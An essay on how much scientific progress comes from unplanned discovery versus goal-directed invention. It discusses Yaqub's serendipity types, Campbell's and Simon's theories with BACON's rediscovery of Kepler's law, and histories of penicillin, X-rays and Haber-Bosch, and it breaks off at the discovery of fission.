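# Unplanned Discovery, Goal-Directed Invention and the Limits of Foresight

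## The question and its terms

People make some discoveries and inventions by solving a problem they set out to solve, and others while looking for something else or for nothing in particular. People who study science have long disputed how much each route contributes. The dispute matters for research funding, because a government that believes discoveries mostly come as surprises has less reason to tell researchers what to work on. If the important results do tend to be unplanned, it may also be that nobody, however intelligent, can predict what they will be.

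Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, raised these two issues together in a 2011 post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he asked how much of present knowledge came from "dumb luck versus goal-oriented, intelligent problem solving". In response to the common argument that superhuman AI is worrying because humans cannot know what it might come up with, he asked how the AI itself would know. Kruel was arguing against an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which an AI improves itself and each improvement speeds the next, but both questions make sense without that argument.

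Kruel paired discovery with luck and invention with planning, though some ordinary cases don't fit this pairing. He used "discovery" to mean finding things nobody had thought to look for, and likened it to random mutation in evolution. By "invention" he meant goal-oriented research and development "within known conceptual bounds".

### Known and unknown unknowns

Kruel relied on the distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". His post opens with the best-known statement of it, which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made at a news briefing in February 2002. American weapons engineers had already used both terms in the 1960s.

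A known unknown is a question one can state but not yet answer. Ohid Yaqub (2017), in *Serendipity*, a study of how unplanned discoveries happen, quotes a good example from the history of physics: does uranium, when one irradiates it, produce radium? The experimenters could put that question clearly and design tests to settle it. They did not know the answer, but they knew what an answer would look like. (What they actually found was nuclear fission, which mattered more than radium would have.)

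An unknown unknown is a possibility that a person has not conceived of and so cannot ask about. X-rays were an unknown unknown until Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895. A surgeon in 1890 might well have wanted to see a broken bone without cutting, but he could not have asked how long to expose a photographic plate or what dose of radiation a patient could tolerate.

Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on the person. The physicist George Gamow predicted the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe about two decades before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected it. Penzias and Wilson had not heard of the prediction, and they understood their measurements only after contacting other physicists. The radiation was therefore a known unknown for Gamow but an unknown unknown for Penzias and Wilson. Yaqub contrasts this with the Higgs boson, a particle that was also predicted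 decades before it was detected, but which physicists detected because they were looking for it.

### Four questions inside "luck or planning"

To ask whether a result came from luck or planning is to ask at least four things at once:

- Did anyone state a target?
- Was the result that target?
- Did the route to it go as planned?
- Did it take skill to recognise the result?

Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanisation, the process that makes rubber usable in heat and cold, is a simple case to try them on. Goodyear had a target, which he had worked towards for about ten years, and the result was what he had been looking for. He reached it by accident, when a mixture of rubber and sulphur that he had not planned to heat touched a hot stove. Recognising the result took at least some skill, since a cook who found the same lump on the stove would probably have thrown it away. The answers are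 therefore yes, yes, no and yes. The case is hard to place on either side of Kruel's pairing, because the work was goal-directed invention (it started from a stated problem and was judged by progress towards solving it) but still depended on an accident.

The answers are different for sildenafil, which Pfizer sells as Viagra. Pfizer's target was angina, but the drug did poorly against it. Trial participants reported another effect, and the company pursued that instead. The result was not the target, although the trial itself went largely as a trial should. Saloni Dattani (2026), in *Science isn't a series of lucky accidents*, rejects several famous stories of accidental discovery but expects this one to hold up because side effects are difficult to predict.

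The question about the route is ambiguous. Salvarsan, an early drug against syphilis, was the 606th preparation in Paul Ehrlich's programme. Ehrlich planned to make compounds and test them, but he could not have said in advance which one would work. Some writers therefore call the result serendipitous, while others would call it the model of planned research, and both have the facts right. The double helix raises a different difficulty. James Watson and Francis Crick were racing to solve a defined problem, but Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who understood hydrogen bonds, happened to be in Watson's laboratory and could correct their model of how the bases pair. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* accepts that this step was serendipitous but denies that the discovery as a whole was. How the double helix is classified therefore depends on whether one counts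 steps or whole discoveries.

Recognition takes more than careful observation. In *On Serendipity in Science*, Samantha Copeland (2017) retells a case that the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described in 1958. Two scientists, Thomas and Kellner, noticed at almost the same time that the ears of their laboratory rabbits had gone floppy. Both found this odd and thought it worth pursuing. Thomas pursued it far enough to learn how the enzyme papain affects the structure of ear cartilage, while Kellner was drawn into other lines of research. Barber and Fox could find no real difference between the two original observations. The difference was in what happened afterwards, which depended partly on practical matters such as the supply of rabbits and the time available.

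### Walpole's word and Merton's use of it

"Serendipity" is the usual name for part of this subject. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in a letter of 1754, after a tale about three princes of Serendip. On the road to Persia, the princes notice things that are of no use until they meet a man who has lost his camel and needs to know what they saw. Walpole wrote that the princes made discoveries, by "accidents and sagacity", of things they "were not in quest of". Sagacity is the skill of recognition. The second phrase excludes anyone who finds what he was looking for, even if he finds it in an unusual way.

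The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s. In 1948 he described a "serendipity pattern" in research, in which an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" leads someone to develop a new theory or extend an old one. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the observer expected. Merton thought the experience fairly common. He was interested in how a finding affected later research as well as in what the finder had been looking for. In unpublished notes that Yaqub read in Merton's archive, he called Walpole's rule "too restrictive" and remarked that there are "degrees of serendipity".

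Goodyear is the test case for this disagreement. Royston Roberts, who wrote a popular book on accidental discoveries in 1989, classed his discovery as "pseudoserendipity" because Goodyear found what he was looking for. Copeland thinks it is serendipity like the others. Goodyear was not using the stove that day to test a hypothesis about heating rubber, so he was not pursuing the result at that moment, although he had sought it for years. Her reading seems more useful, so "serendipity" here means a valuable finding that someone recognised as valuable and that was either unsought or reached by an unplanned route.

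Copeland adds that people can call a discovery serendipitous only once they know that its outcome was valuable. Nobody keeps a list of the odd observations that led nowhere, and Kellner's is on record mainly because Thomas's led to a discovery. Researchers therefore cannot use a collection of happy accidents to estimate how often accidents turn out well.

### Yaqub's four types and four mechanisms

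Yaqub, who studies innovation at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and built a database of 118 discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous. He dropped eight that were cases of two people making the same discovery independently, and sorted the rest by two of the four questions above: whether there was a target, and what the result solved.

| Type | Was there a target? | What did the result solve? |
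| --- | --- | --- |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem |
| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later |

The discovery of sildenafil was Walpolian. So was Eduard Buchner's in 1897. He wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, and found that yeast extract with no living cells could still ferment sugar, which opened the field of enzymology. Goodyear's discovery was Mertonian, and so was that of John Cade, who in 1948 suspected that uric acid was involved in mania. He injected it as a lithium salt and saw dramatic effects, which turned out to come from the lithium rather than the uric acid.

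Bushian serendipity is named after Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 plan for American science argued that useful discoveries often come from remote and unexpected sources. It arises from undirected exploration, which aims at no particular result and follows whatever looks new or interesting, or from no research at all. Yaqub's example is Constantin Fahlberg, who was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin. There was already demand for sweeteners. In Stephanian serendipity, the discovery comes before the demand. The type is named after the economist Paula Stephan, who wrote of "finding answers to questions not yet posed". In 1903, Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken pieces kept their shape because a film of dried cellulose nitrate held them together. He learned only afterwards how badly flying glass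 was injuring people in car accidents, and his discovery led to safety glass.

The table has no row for a discovery that goes to plan. The two answers for such a discovery would be the same as for a Mertonian one (there was a target, and the result hit it), and the two kinds differ only in the route taken. This makes Mertonian serendipity hard to count. Researchers can find Walpolian cases by comparing a project's stated aims with its results, and Yaqub later did something similar with research grants. But they can't identify a Mertonian case without knowing what happened in the laboratory. Scientific papers tend to leave that out, and the biologist Peter Medawar even asked whether the scientific paper is a fraud.

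Yaqub also distinguishes four mechanisms, meaning conditions that must be in place for serendipity to happen. He thinks each is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone.

Theory matters in unplanned discovery because an event can surprise only a person who expected something else. The observer matters too. Many scientists had operated on the African frog whose skin contains the antimicrobial substance magainin, but only Michael Zasloff noticed it. Error can also help in moderation, which Max Delbrück, a physicist who turned to biology, called the principle of "limited sloppiness". His example was research on how many bacteria survive ultraviolet light. Careful researchers always used the same lighting and found nothing odd, but Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco left some plates nearer a window than others and so found that daylight changes the survival rate. Finally,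 networks matter because other people can tell researchers what they have found, as other physicists did for Penzias and Wilson.

The observer's instruments also matter. *Predictable serendipity* (*Scientometrics*, 2026) emphasizes them almost exclusively, arguing that new tools commonly trigger the discoveries people call serendipitous and that several researchers with the same tool could have made them. If so, a finding can surprise the person who makes it and still be fairly predictable for the field, so anyone asking whether it was planned needs to specify by whom.

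The taxonomy draws good distinctions, but it is not evidence of how common each type is. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible. Merton wrote himself marginal notes to check whether such stories were authentic, but mostly never managed to. A discovery's type also depends on the period considered. Goodyear looks Bushian at the moment at the stove, when he had no plan to heat rubber and stumbled on something useful, but he is Mertonian if the ten years before it are included. Teflon's type changed over time. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant and got a polymer too expensive to be useful, which Yaqub classes as Stephanian. The discovery became Walpolian when the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that would resist a corrosive gas. Even whether research had a target can depend on whose perspective one takes, since Fahlberg was free to look around within a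 programme that a sugar import company set up and maintained.

### What counts as major progress

Even if every discovery were classified correctly, the share of discoveries that came by luck would not be the share of progress that came by luck. Yaqub illustrates this with a chain of discoveries that starts from quinine, the malaria drug. In the 1850s William Perkin was trying to synthesise quinine and got a dye from coal tar instead. Ehrlich later found that dyes could stain some bacteria and leave others alone, which suggested to him that a chemical might kill them just as selectively. Gerhard Domagk and others tested dyes as medicines and arrived at the sulfonamide drugs, although the dye part proved unnecessary. Yaqub follows the chain as far as mass-produced penicillin and counts eight serendipitous episodes in it, perhaps more, depending on how one counts. Counting episodes can't show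 whether a few accidents in such a chain contributed more to progress than many planned successes elsewhere, or whether the planned work between the accidents deserves most of the credit.

Studies' estimates of serendipity's contribution to research range from 8.3% to 35%, according to Varsity, a student newspaper and so not a strong authority. The range could be this wide because the studies measured different things.

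Researchers have mostly measured progress in four ways, each of which favours some kinds of progress over others. Citations, the number of times later papers refer to a paper, measure influence on other researchers but reveal little about use outside science. New drugs are closer to a benefit people can feel, but they cover only one industry, and one in which a planned human trial can easily reveal a second use. Studies of weapons can start from a finished system and trace the research it needed, but this gets harder the further back the research lies, so they are most likely to miss old and general discoveries. Solved problems, the usual measure for mathematics and for AI systems, are the easiest to score because someone wrote the question down beforehand. For the same reason, a list of problems can contain only known unknowns, so this measure leaves out discoveries that nobody had thought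 to ask for.

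## Two theories of how new ideas arise

Yaqub's types classify discoveries after they have happened and do not explain how anyone comes to have the idea. Two American researchers gave opposed explanations. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that people can reach new knowledge only by trying things without knowing which will work. If so, even the best-planned project depends on trials whose results nobody could foresee. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, thought that scientists make discoveries much as other people solve puzzles, using rules of thumb to decide what to try next. On his view, a discovery that looks like luck may have come out of an ordinary search.

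### Campbell's blind variation

Campbell called his theory "blind variation and selective retention". A person produces candidate ideas, tests them and keeps the ones that pass. The variation is blind if the person does not know beforehand which candidates will work.

Suppose a chemist wants to know which of ten compounds kills a certain bacterium. She may have used what she already knew to choose those ten out of a thousand, but that knowledge doesn't help her choose among the ten. If she already knew that the third would work, testing it would teach her nothing, so she can learn which one works only by testing compounds without knowing the result in advance. Campbell thought the same was true of every gain in knowledge: "in going beyond what is already known, one cannot but go blindly."

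Campbell also had an answer to the objection that people have good reasons for what they try. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web page that follows his later work, grants that people who tackle a practical problem usually expect some things to work and others to fail. It attributes those expectations to the successes and failures they remember from earlier trials.

A search can be blind without being random. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), a set of slides by the psychologist Dean Simonton, illustrates this with a radar beam, which sweeps in a fixed order that has no connection with where the aircraft are. Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) quotes Campbell's own definition, in which trials are independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one and no more likely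 at one point in the series than at another. Ehrlich's numbered preparations could be blind in this sense if he had no way of ranking them.

The theory also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can acquire knowledge without already having some. According to Campbell, the searcher doesn't need to know the solution, only how to judge a candidate when it turns up. *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), another set of Simonton's slides, connects the theory with the No Free Lunch theorems. These mathematical results show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. A rule of thumb therefore helps only if it suits the problem, and a searcher who knows that it does already has some knowledge.

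Campbell offered little evidence for his theory. Simonton, who supports it, complains that the 1960 article contained neither data nor a formal proof and mostly quoted philosophers who agreed with it. (One of them, Alexander Bain, had published a version of the theory in 1855, four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which is one reason Simonton denies that the theory depends on an analogy with evolution.) There is also some testimony from scientists, such as Michael Faraday's remark that even the most successful investigators see less than a tenth of their suggestions and preliminary conclusions come true. That fits Campbell's theory, but it would also fit a guided search with a high failure rate.

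### Simonton's formulas

Simonton thought the argument over Campbell's theory had lasted fifty years because neither side had defined "blind" or "creative". He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p*, the initial probability that the person will come up with the idea
- *u*, its utility, which is often just 1 if the idea works and 0 if it doesn't
- *v*, how well the person knows the utility before testing the idea

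All three are subjective: they describe one person's situation and not what other people know. He then defines an idea's sightedness *s* and its creativity *c*:

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

A sighted idea comes readily to mind and works, as the person already knew it would. A creative idea also works, but it was unlikely to occur to the person and its success was a surprise. For a set of *k* ideas, Simonton defines sightedness *S* as the average of the sightedness *s* of each idea, and blindness as 1 − *S*.

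The psychologist Norman Maier's two-string problem, from 1931, is a good worked example. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and the task is to tie them together using objects in the room. Most people found routine answers, such as lengthening one string with an extension cord. A few tied a pair of pliers to one string, set it swinging, and caught it while holding the other. The probabilities below are invented.

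| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Sightedness *s* | Creativity *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lengthen a string with the cord | 0.70 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.630 | 0.030 |
| Swing the pliers as a pendulum | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.855 |
| Pull harder on one string | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The pendulum has a creativity of 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855 and a sightedness of 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The whole set has a sightedness of 0.635 ÷ 3, or about 0.21, and so a blindness of about 0.79. Maier's participants usually needed a hint to think of the pendulum, and previous practice with pendulums made them no more likely to think of it.

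The number *v* excludes lucky guesses. Without it, someone who always calls heads would count as sighted when betting on a coin that, unknown to them, is loaded towards heads. Including *v* also means that two people can have the same idea with different degrees of creativity. Two inventors independently arrived at the Pelton water wheel. One adapted it from an earlier invention, while the other came upon it by accident and was surprised that it worked, so only the second was highly creative by Simonton's definition.

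The formulas imply that a highly creative idea cannot be highly sighted, though a blind idea can still be dull or useless. Simonton knows that this looks like a tautology, because *p* and *v* raise one score and lower the other by definition. He replies that the formulas also predict that creativity should vary widely among blind ideas and very little among sighted ones, and that a few ideas should score far above the rest. This reply isn't very convincing, because those patterns follow from multiplying the three numbers together, and the support he cites for them here is a computer simulation. He reviews evidence from real creative work elsewhere, but the formulas themselves can't establish how blind any particular discoverer was.

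They also have the odd consequence that an idea that fails, which has *u* = 0 and therefore *s* = 0, counts as completely blind even if the person was certain it would fail. Simonton avoids this by assuming that people discard such ideas before trying them, as physicists ignore hypotheses that violate the conservation of energy.

### Simon's search

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw argued in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that discovery needs no special theory. Scientists break a large problem into smaller ones and solve those with the methods people use on any unfamiliar problem. Experts working in a familiar area use "strong" methods, which exploit detailed knowledge of the subject. In a new area nobody has that knowledge, so even great scientists, like novices, fall back on "weak" methods, which work in any subject but involve much more trial and error.

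The simplest weak method is to generate candidates and test them. Heuristic search improves on this by using rules of thumb to favour promising candidates, typically by modifying earlier ones based on their results.

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s, was meant to show that a few such rules are enough to find real scientific laws. The name refers to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to build its laws up from observations. The best-known test was Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round. In simplified form, the rules that matter here are these:

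1. If a quantity has the same value for every planet, report it as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them.

The table applies them to the four inner planets, using the distances and periods listed in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances are in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun).

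| Planet | Distance *D* | Period *P* (days) | *D*/*P* (thousandths) | *D*²/*P* (thousandths) | *D*³/*P*² (millionths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 87.97 | 4.400 | 1.703 | 7.496 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 224.70 | 3.219 | 2.328 | 7.496 |
| Earth | 1.0000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.496 |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 686.98 | 2.218 | 3.379 | 7.495 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) both vary, but they rise together, so BACON divides one by the other to get *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That quantity rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two to get its third new quantity, *D*³/*P*², which is the same for all four planets to within about 0.01%. This is Kepler's law that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

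BACON.4, the version in the 1981 paper, could also treat the laws it had found as data and look for further laws relating them. From measurements on gases, it first found that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature, then how that constant depends on temperature, and finally the ideal gas law.

Heuristic search doesn't need a stated target. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which Simon and colleagues discuss alongside BACON, started with more than a hundred concepts from set theory and searched for new ones that scored well on a long list of criteria for being interesting. In about an hour of computing time, it arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes, and produced Goldbach's conjecture that every even number is the sum of two primes. This search is closer to undirected exploration than to goal-directed invention, although Lenat had to specify what counts as interesting.

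### KEKADA and surprise

BACON works on a finished table of data, whereas KEKADA, a program that Deepak Kulkarni and Simon wrote in the 1980s, chooses which experiments to do. They modelled it on the biochemist Hans Krebs, who worked out in the early 1930s how the liver makes urea. They relied on the historian Frederic Holmes's reconstruction of that work from Krebs's laboratory notebooks.

Before an experiment, KEKADA sets an expected range for the result. If the result falls inside the range, the program carries on with what it was doing. If not, explaining the result becomes its next problem, and it proposes experiments to find out how widely the effect occurs and what causes it. Krebs was surprised that slices of liver made far more urea from ammonia when he added ornithine, an amino acid. He followed this up and came to see that the reaction uses ornithine and then regenerates it, as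 part of a cycle.

KEKADA uses anomalies to choose what to investigate next, which brings part of serendipity within Simon's theory. Thomas followed up his rabbits' floppy ears, while Kellner did not. KEKADA's rule amounts to doing what Thomas did, and researchers have looked for the same behavior in working laboratories. But the rule needs an expectation to start from, so a program like KEKADA would detect floppy ears only if it had a measurement of the ears and an expected range for that measurement.

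### What BACON's programmers supplied

The usual objection to BACON is that its programmers had done the hard part by giving it the planets' distances and periods and leaving out their colours, sizes and moons. The historian of science Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, gives a worse example from optics. BACON.4 found the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, but the programmers had told it to examine the sines.

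Some of the data were artificial too. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three imaginary planets at distances 1, 4 and 9, with periods 1, 8 and 27, which its makers admitted they had contrived. Heeffer points out that the formula *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 3/5 fits those planets equally well, and suspects that the programmers set up the rules so that BACON would find Kepler's law instead. This matters less than it seems to, because a quadratic formula will fit any three such points, and a fourth planet would distinguish the two formulas. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

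The table of six planets in the 1981 paper also looks artificial. Its last column is 7.5000 for every planet except the Earth, for which it is 7.4956. The real value for Mercury and Venus is also 7.4956, so someone probably calculated the figures for the other five planets from the law. The table above shows that the method works on real planets, but messier data would test it harder. With modern periods and the rounded distances Kepler used in 1618, the last column runs from about 7.50 to 7.55 for the inner planets, and someone then has to tell the program how much variation to ignore.

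BACON would have found the wrong law of refraction if it had used the historical data. Heeffer found that in the standard table, by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, the angles for light passing from air into water fit a simple quadratic formula exactly. The entries rise by steps that shrink by half a degree each time, which suggests that Ptolemy or a later editor adjusted the measurements to fit a pattern. A program that looked for the best simple fit would have found this formula.

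Simon and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the programmers gave BACON the answer. They knew of no formal way to test it, and could only invite people to examine the program for assumptions that would suit only one law. They also conceded that neither BACON nor AM had yet found anything new to science. A better reply to the complaint is that BACON.4 could construct some variables itself. From the accelerations of pairs of blocks joined by a spring, it assigned each block a number that accounted for all the results. That number was the block's mass, which was not in the data BACON.4 was given, although a person had chosen to measure accelerations.

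In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Yulin Qin and Simon also gave 14 people the planetary figures, without saying what the figures represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So people can find the law by this kind of search, but like BACON, these participants were given the right two columns.

Kepler himself seems to have worked differently. He had suitable data for seventeen years before the third law occurred to him on 8 March 1618. He then rejected it because of a mistake in calculation, and came back to it in May. He believed that God had arranged the planets by geometrical and musical proportions, and he often began with a proportion and checked it against the observations. Heeffer plausibly concludes that Kepler found the third law this way, but admits that Kepler left no account of how the idea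 came to him.

### What remains in dispute

The main objection to Campbell is that people's guesses are plainly better than blind. Simonton answers that blindness is a matter of degree. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner had argued that a variation either has some direction or has none, and Simonton replies that even legal blindness comes in degrees, since someone with 20/250 vision sees less than someone with 20/200. This means giving up much of what Campbell claimed, because a creative idea can then be partly guided. How much it was guided must be judged case by case.

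Simon's side moves in the same direction when it accepts that weak methods are about as inefficient as random search if the searcher knows little about the problem. The two theories can then give compatible descriptions of the same run of BACON. In his 2015 slides, Simonton counts the search for Kepler's law as blind variation that heuristics cut by half, while Simon calls it heuristic search. In both descriptions, the program couldn't predict which quantity would be constant, but its rules prevented many useless attempts.

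They still disagree about whether a search can improve as it goes along. Campbell's definition counts a search as blind only if a correct trial is no more likely late in the series than early. BACON's run was not blind by that definition, because each new quantity depended on the trend in the ones before it. Simonton's formulas don't settle the matter, because they treat all the candidates at once, which he lists as a simplification. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, reports and argues against Bruce Neilson's looser reading of Campbell, which counts a rule of thumb as blind so long as it might be wrong. That reading would save the theory, but it would make almost all research blind, and the word would no longer distinguish Kepler from someone picking formulas at random.

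The origin of the guidance is also disputed. Campbell's followers say that every useful rule of thumb came from earlier blind trials. Simon's theory doesn't depend on this claim, which would be hard to check for a rule as general as "if two quantities rise together, divide one by the other".

Neither theory explains very well how an idea becomes a candidate in the first place. BACON's search space, everything it could in principle reach, was limited to what its rules could build from the quantities in the table. Simonton assigns a probability of zero to an idea that a person can't yet reach, and says that some outside stimulus may later bring it within reach, as the overflowing bath did for Archimedes. This describes an unknown unknown becoming thinkable but doesn't provide a way to make that happen.

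Kepler's failed attempt at the law of refraction, published in 1604, shows how much can depend on which hypotheses a person tries. He assumed that some ratio between two lines in his diagram of a light ray would stay the same at every angle. Heeffer counts eleven such hypotheses, all of which Kepler rejected. Kepler complained that he had followed "an almost blind plan of enquiry", but Heeffer thinks he was being unfair to himself, because his diagram contained the correct ratio and he merely failed to try it. Kepler knew what sort of answer to look for, but not which one to pick. Part of that knowledge came from medieval writers on optics, who had already divided light rays into components.

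## Histories of accidental and planned discoveries

Kepler left no account of how his third law came to him. Historians know enough about the work behind penicillin, X-rays, the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia, and the atomic bomb to ask which steps somebody intended.

| Case | Step | Did someone intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penicillin | A mould contaminates Alexander Fleming's plate (1928) | No |
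| | Fleming tests the mould against various bacteria (1928) | Yes |
| | An Oxford group purifies penicillin and tries it as a drug (from 1938) | Yes |
| X-rays | A screen glows near Wilhelm Röntgen's covered tube (1895) | Probably not |
| | Röntgen tests what the rays pass through (1895) | Yes |
| Haber–Bosch | Fritz Haber makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen (1909) | Yes |
| | Carl Bosch's company finds a cheap catalyst and opens a factory (1913) | Yes, but nobody knew which catalyst would work |
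| Atomic bomb | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in irradiated uranium (1938) | No |
| | Physicists measure whether a chain reaction is possible (1939) | Yes |
| | The US government builds a bomb (1942–1945) | Yes, with an unplanned change of design |

### Penicillin

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, reported in 1929 that a mould had contaminated one of his plates of staphylococci and that the colonies around it had turned transparent. In the usual story, he had left the plate out over his summer holiday and noticed the mould when he came back on 3 September 1928.

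Other bacteriologists could not reproduce this, and Blake explains why in *The Penicillin Myth* (2025). Penicillin stops bacteria from rebuilding their cell walls. Bacteria do this only while growing, so penicillin has no visible effect on a full-grown colony. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over grown colonies and saw no change. The mould also usually won't grow on a plate already full of bacteria. A plate like the one in Fleming's photograph is easy to make by growing the mould first, but no trained bacteriologist would knowingly have put bacteria on a mouldy plate.

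Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, found a solution to this problem in the 1960s. He supposed that the spore and the bacteria landed at about the same time, that Fleming did not incubate the plate, and that the room was cool. Staphylococci grow fastest at 37°C and very slowly in the cold, while the mould is much less sensitive to temperature, so the mould could have made its penicillin before the bacteria had grown much. Hare tried this and had a plate like Fleming's within five days. The method worked reliably if the temperature stayed below 20°C for four or five days. He then looked up the weather for 1928 and found that a heatwave had ended on 28 July, around the start of Fleming's holiday. Over the next nine days the temperature went above 20°C only twice.

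The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed a different sequence of events in 1989. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould dates from 30 October, nearly two months after his return, and describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould before adding the bacteria. Fleming had spent years testing tears, egg white, snail slime and many other substances for lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme he had discovered. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming routinely tested the mould for lysozyme too, and was surprised to find that it affected bacteria that lysozyme does not. On this account, Fleming prepared the plate in the photograph later, as an illustration.

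Blake prefers this version because Hare's needs several coincidences. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a rare combination of events would explain why nobody had discovered penicillin earlier. Laboratory plates often went mouldy, and Hare pointed out that if ordinary contamination had been enough, someone would probably have made the discovery while Fleming was a child. Root-Bernstein also has to assume a first lysozyme test that Fleming never wrote down. Blake acknowledged in a discussion at Asimov Press that he could not get access to the notebooks and took their contents from Hare's and Root-Bernstein's books.

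In Hare's account, the discovery of penicillin depended on a cold spell in the summer of 1928. Root-Bernstein argues that Fleming was looking for one antibacterial substance and found another, which would make the case Walpolian in Yaqub's terms. Fleming may also have left the plate out of the incubator deliberately. According to *Alexander Fleming: a second look*, it was one of several he had left on the bench for about a month to see how room temperature affected the colonies.

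Turning the observation into a drug took much longer. Neither Fleming nor anyone else could purify penicillin for a decade, although *The Discovery of Penicillin* notes that he sent the mould to anybody who asked for it. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, records that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated eye infections in newborn babies with it in 1930, but few people followed this up. In 1938 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford came across Fleming's paper, and from then on the work had a stated target. By 1940 they had shown that penicillin helped infected mice. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Fleming* calls their colleague Norman Heatley's contribution indispensable, and adds that by the end of the war Britain and the United States were producing billions of units. The Oxford group's problems were all known unknowns (how to extract the substance, purify it, test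 it and make enough of it), but nobody could have listed them before someone noticed what the mould did.

### X-rays

Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays, the streams of electrons inside a partly evacuated glass tube. As *125 years of head and neck radiotherapy* describes it, he had covered the tube with black paper and darkened the room when a discharge lit up a paper screen that happened to be nearby. The black paper did not block the effect, and neither did other materials, but when he put his hand in the way he saw its bones. (Most accounts date this to 8 November 1895, though this one gives 30 November.)

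The glow Röntgen saw was an anomaly because cathode rays travel only a few centimetres through air. The presence of a screen that could glow was less accidental, since physicists used its coating, barium platinocyanide, to detect invisible radiation. This fits the argument in *Predictable serendipity* that tools commonly trigger the discoveries people attribute to luck.

Nearly everything Röntgen did next was deliberate. He turned the surprise into a series of questions he could state, much as KEKADA does. He worked for weeks, through Christmas according to *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, and published a preliminary paper at the end of December. On 1 January 1896 he sent prints of nine radiographs to the physicist Hendrik Lorentz and wrote to about half a dozen other scientists. *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz* (Zonneveld, 2020)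 compares Lorentz's set with the paper to work out how Röntgen did his experiments.

### The Haber–Bosch process

Of the four cases, Haber–Bosch is the closest to planned invention. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that farmers would run short of nitrogen fertiliser. Chemists knew that nitrogen was plentiful in the air, but they needed a way to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia.

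Heat speeds up the reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen, but it also favours the breakdown of ammonia, so a hot reactor makes very little of it. High pressure favours ammonia, because four molecules of gas (one of nitrogen and three of hydrogen) become two. A good catalyst makes the reaction fast enough at a lower temperature. Wilhelm Ostwald tried an iron catalyst in 1900 and thought he had succeeded, until the young Carl Bosch showed that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol got a useful yield in 1909, with osmium as the catalyst and a pressure of nearly 200 atmospheres.

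Osmium was far too scarce for industry. At BASF, the German chemical company that took over the process, Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands of tests on other materials. An iron ore from Sweden did surprisingly well, and the team worked out that small amounts of other substances in the ore were helping the iron. Bosch's steel reactors burst because hot hydrogen drew the carbon out of the steel, so he lined them with soft iron. The first factory opened in 1913.

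Everyone involved knew what they were trying to make, but the catalyst search was as blind as Ehrlich's, in the sense that Mittasch could not have picked out the Swedish ore before testing it. The surprise led him to a better version of the catalyst he was already looking for. Ostwald's attempt also shows that a clear target and roughly the right method don't guarantee success.

### The atomic bomb

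Physicists who bombarded uranium with neutrons in the 1930s expected to make elements close to uranium in weight. Hahn and Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, thought they had made radium, but in December 1938 they found that the product behaved exactly like barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that a nucleus might break into large pieces, but nobody had followed it up.

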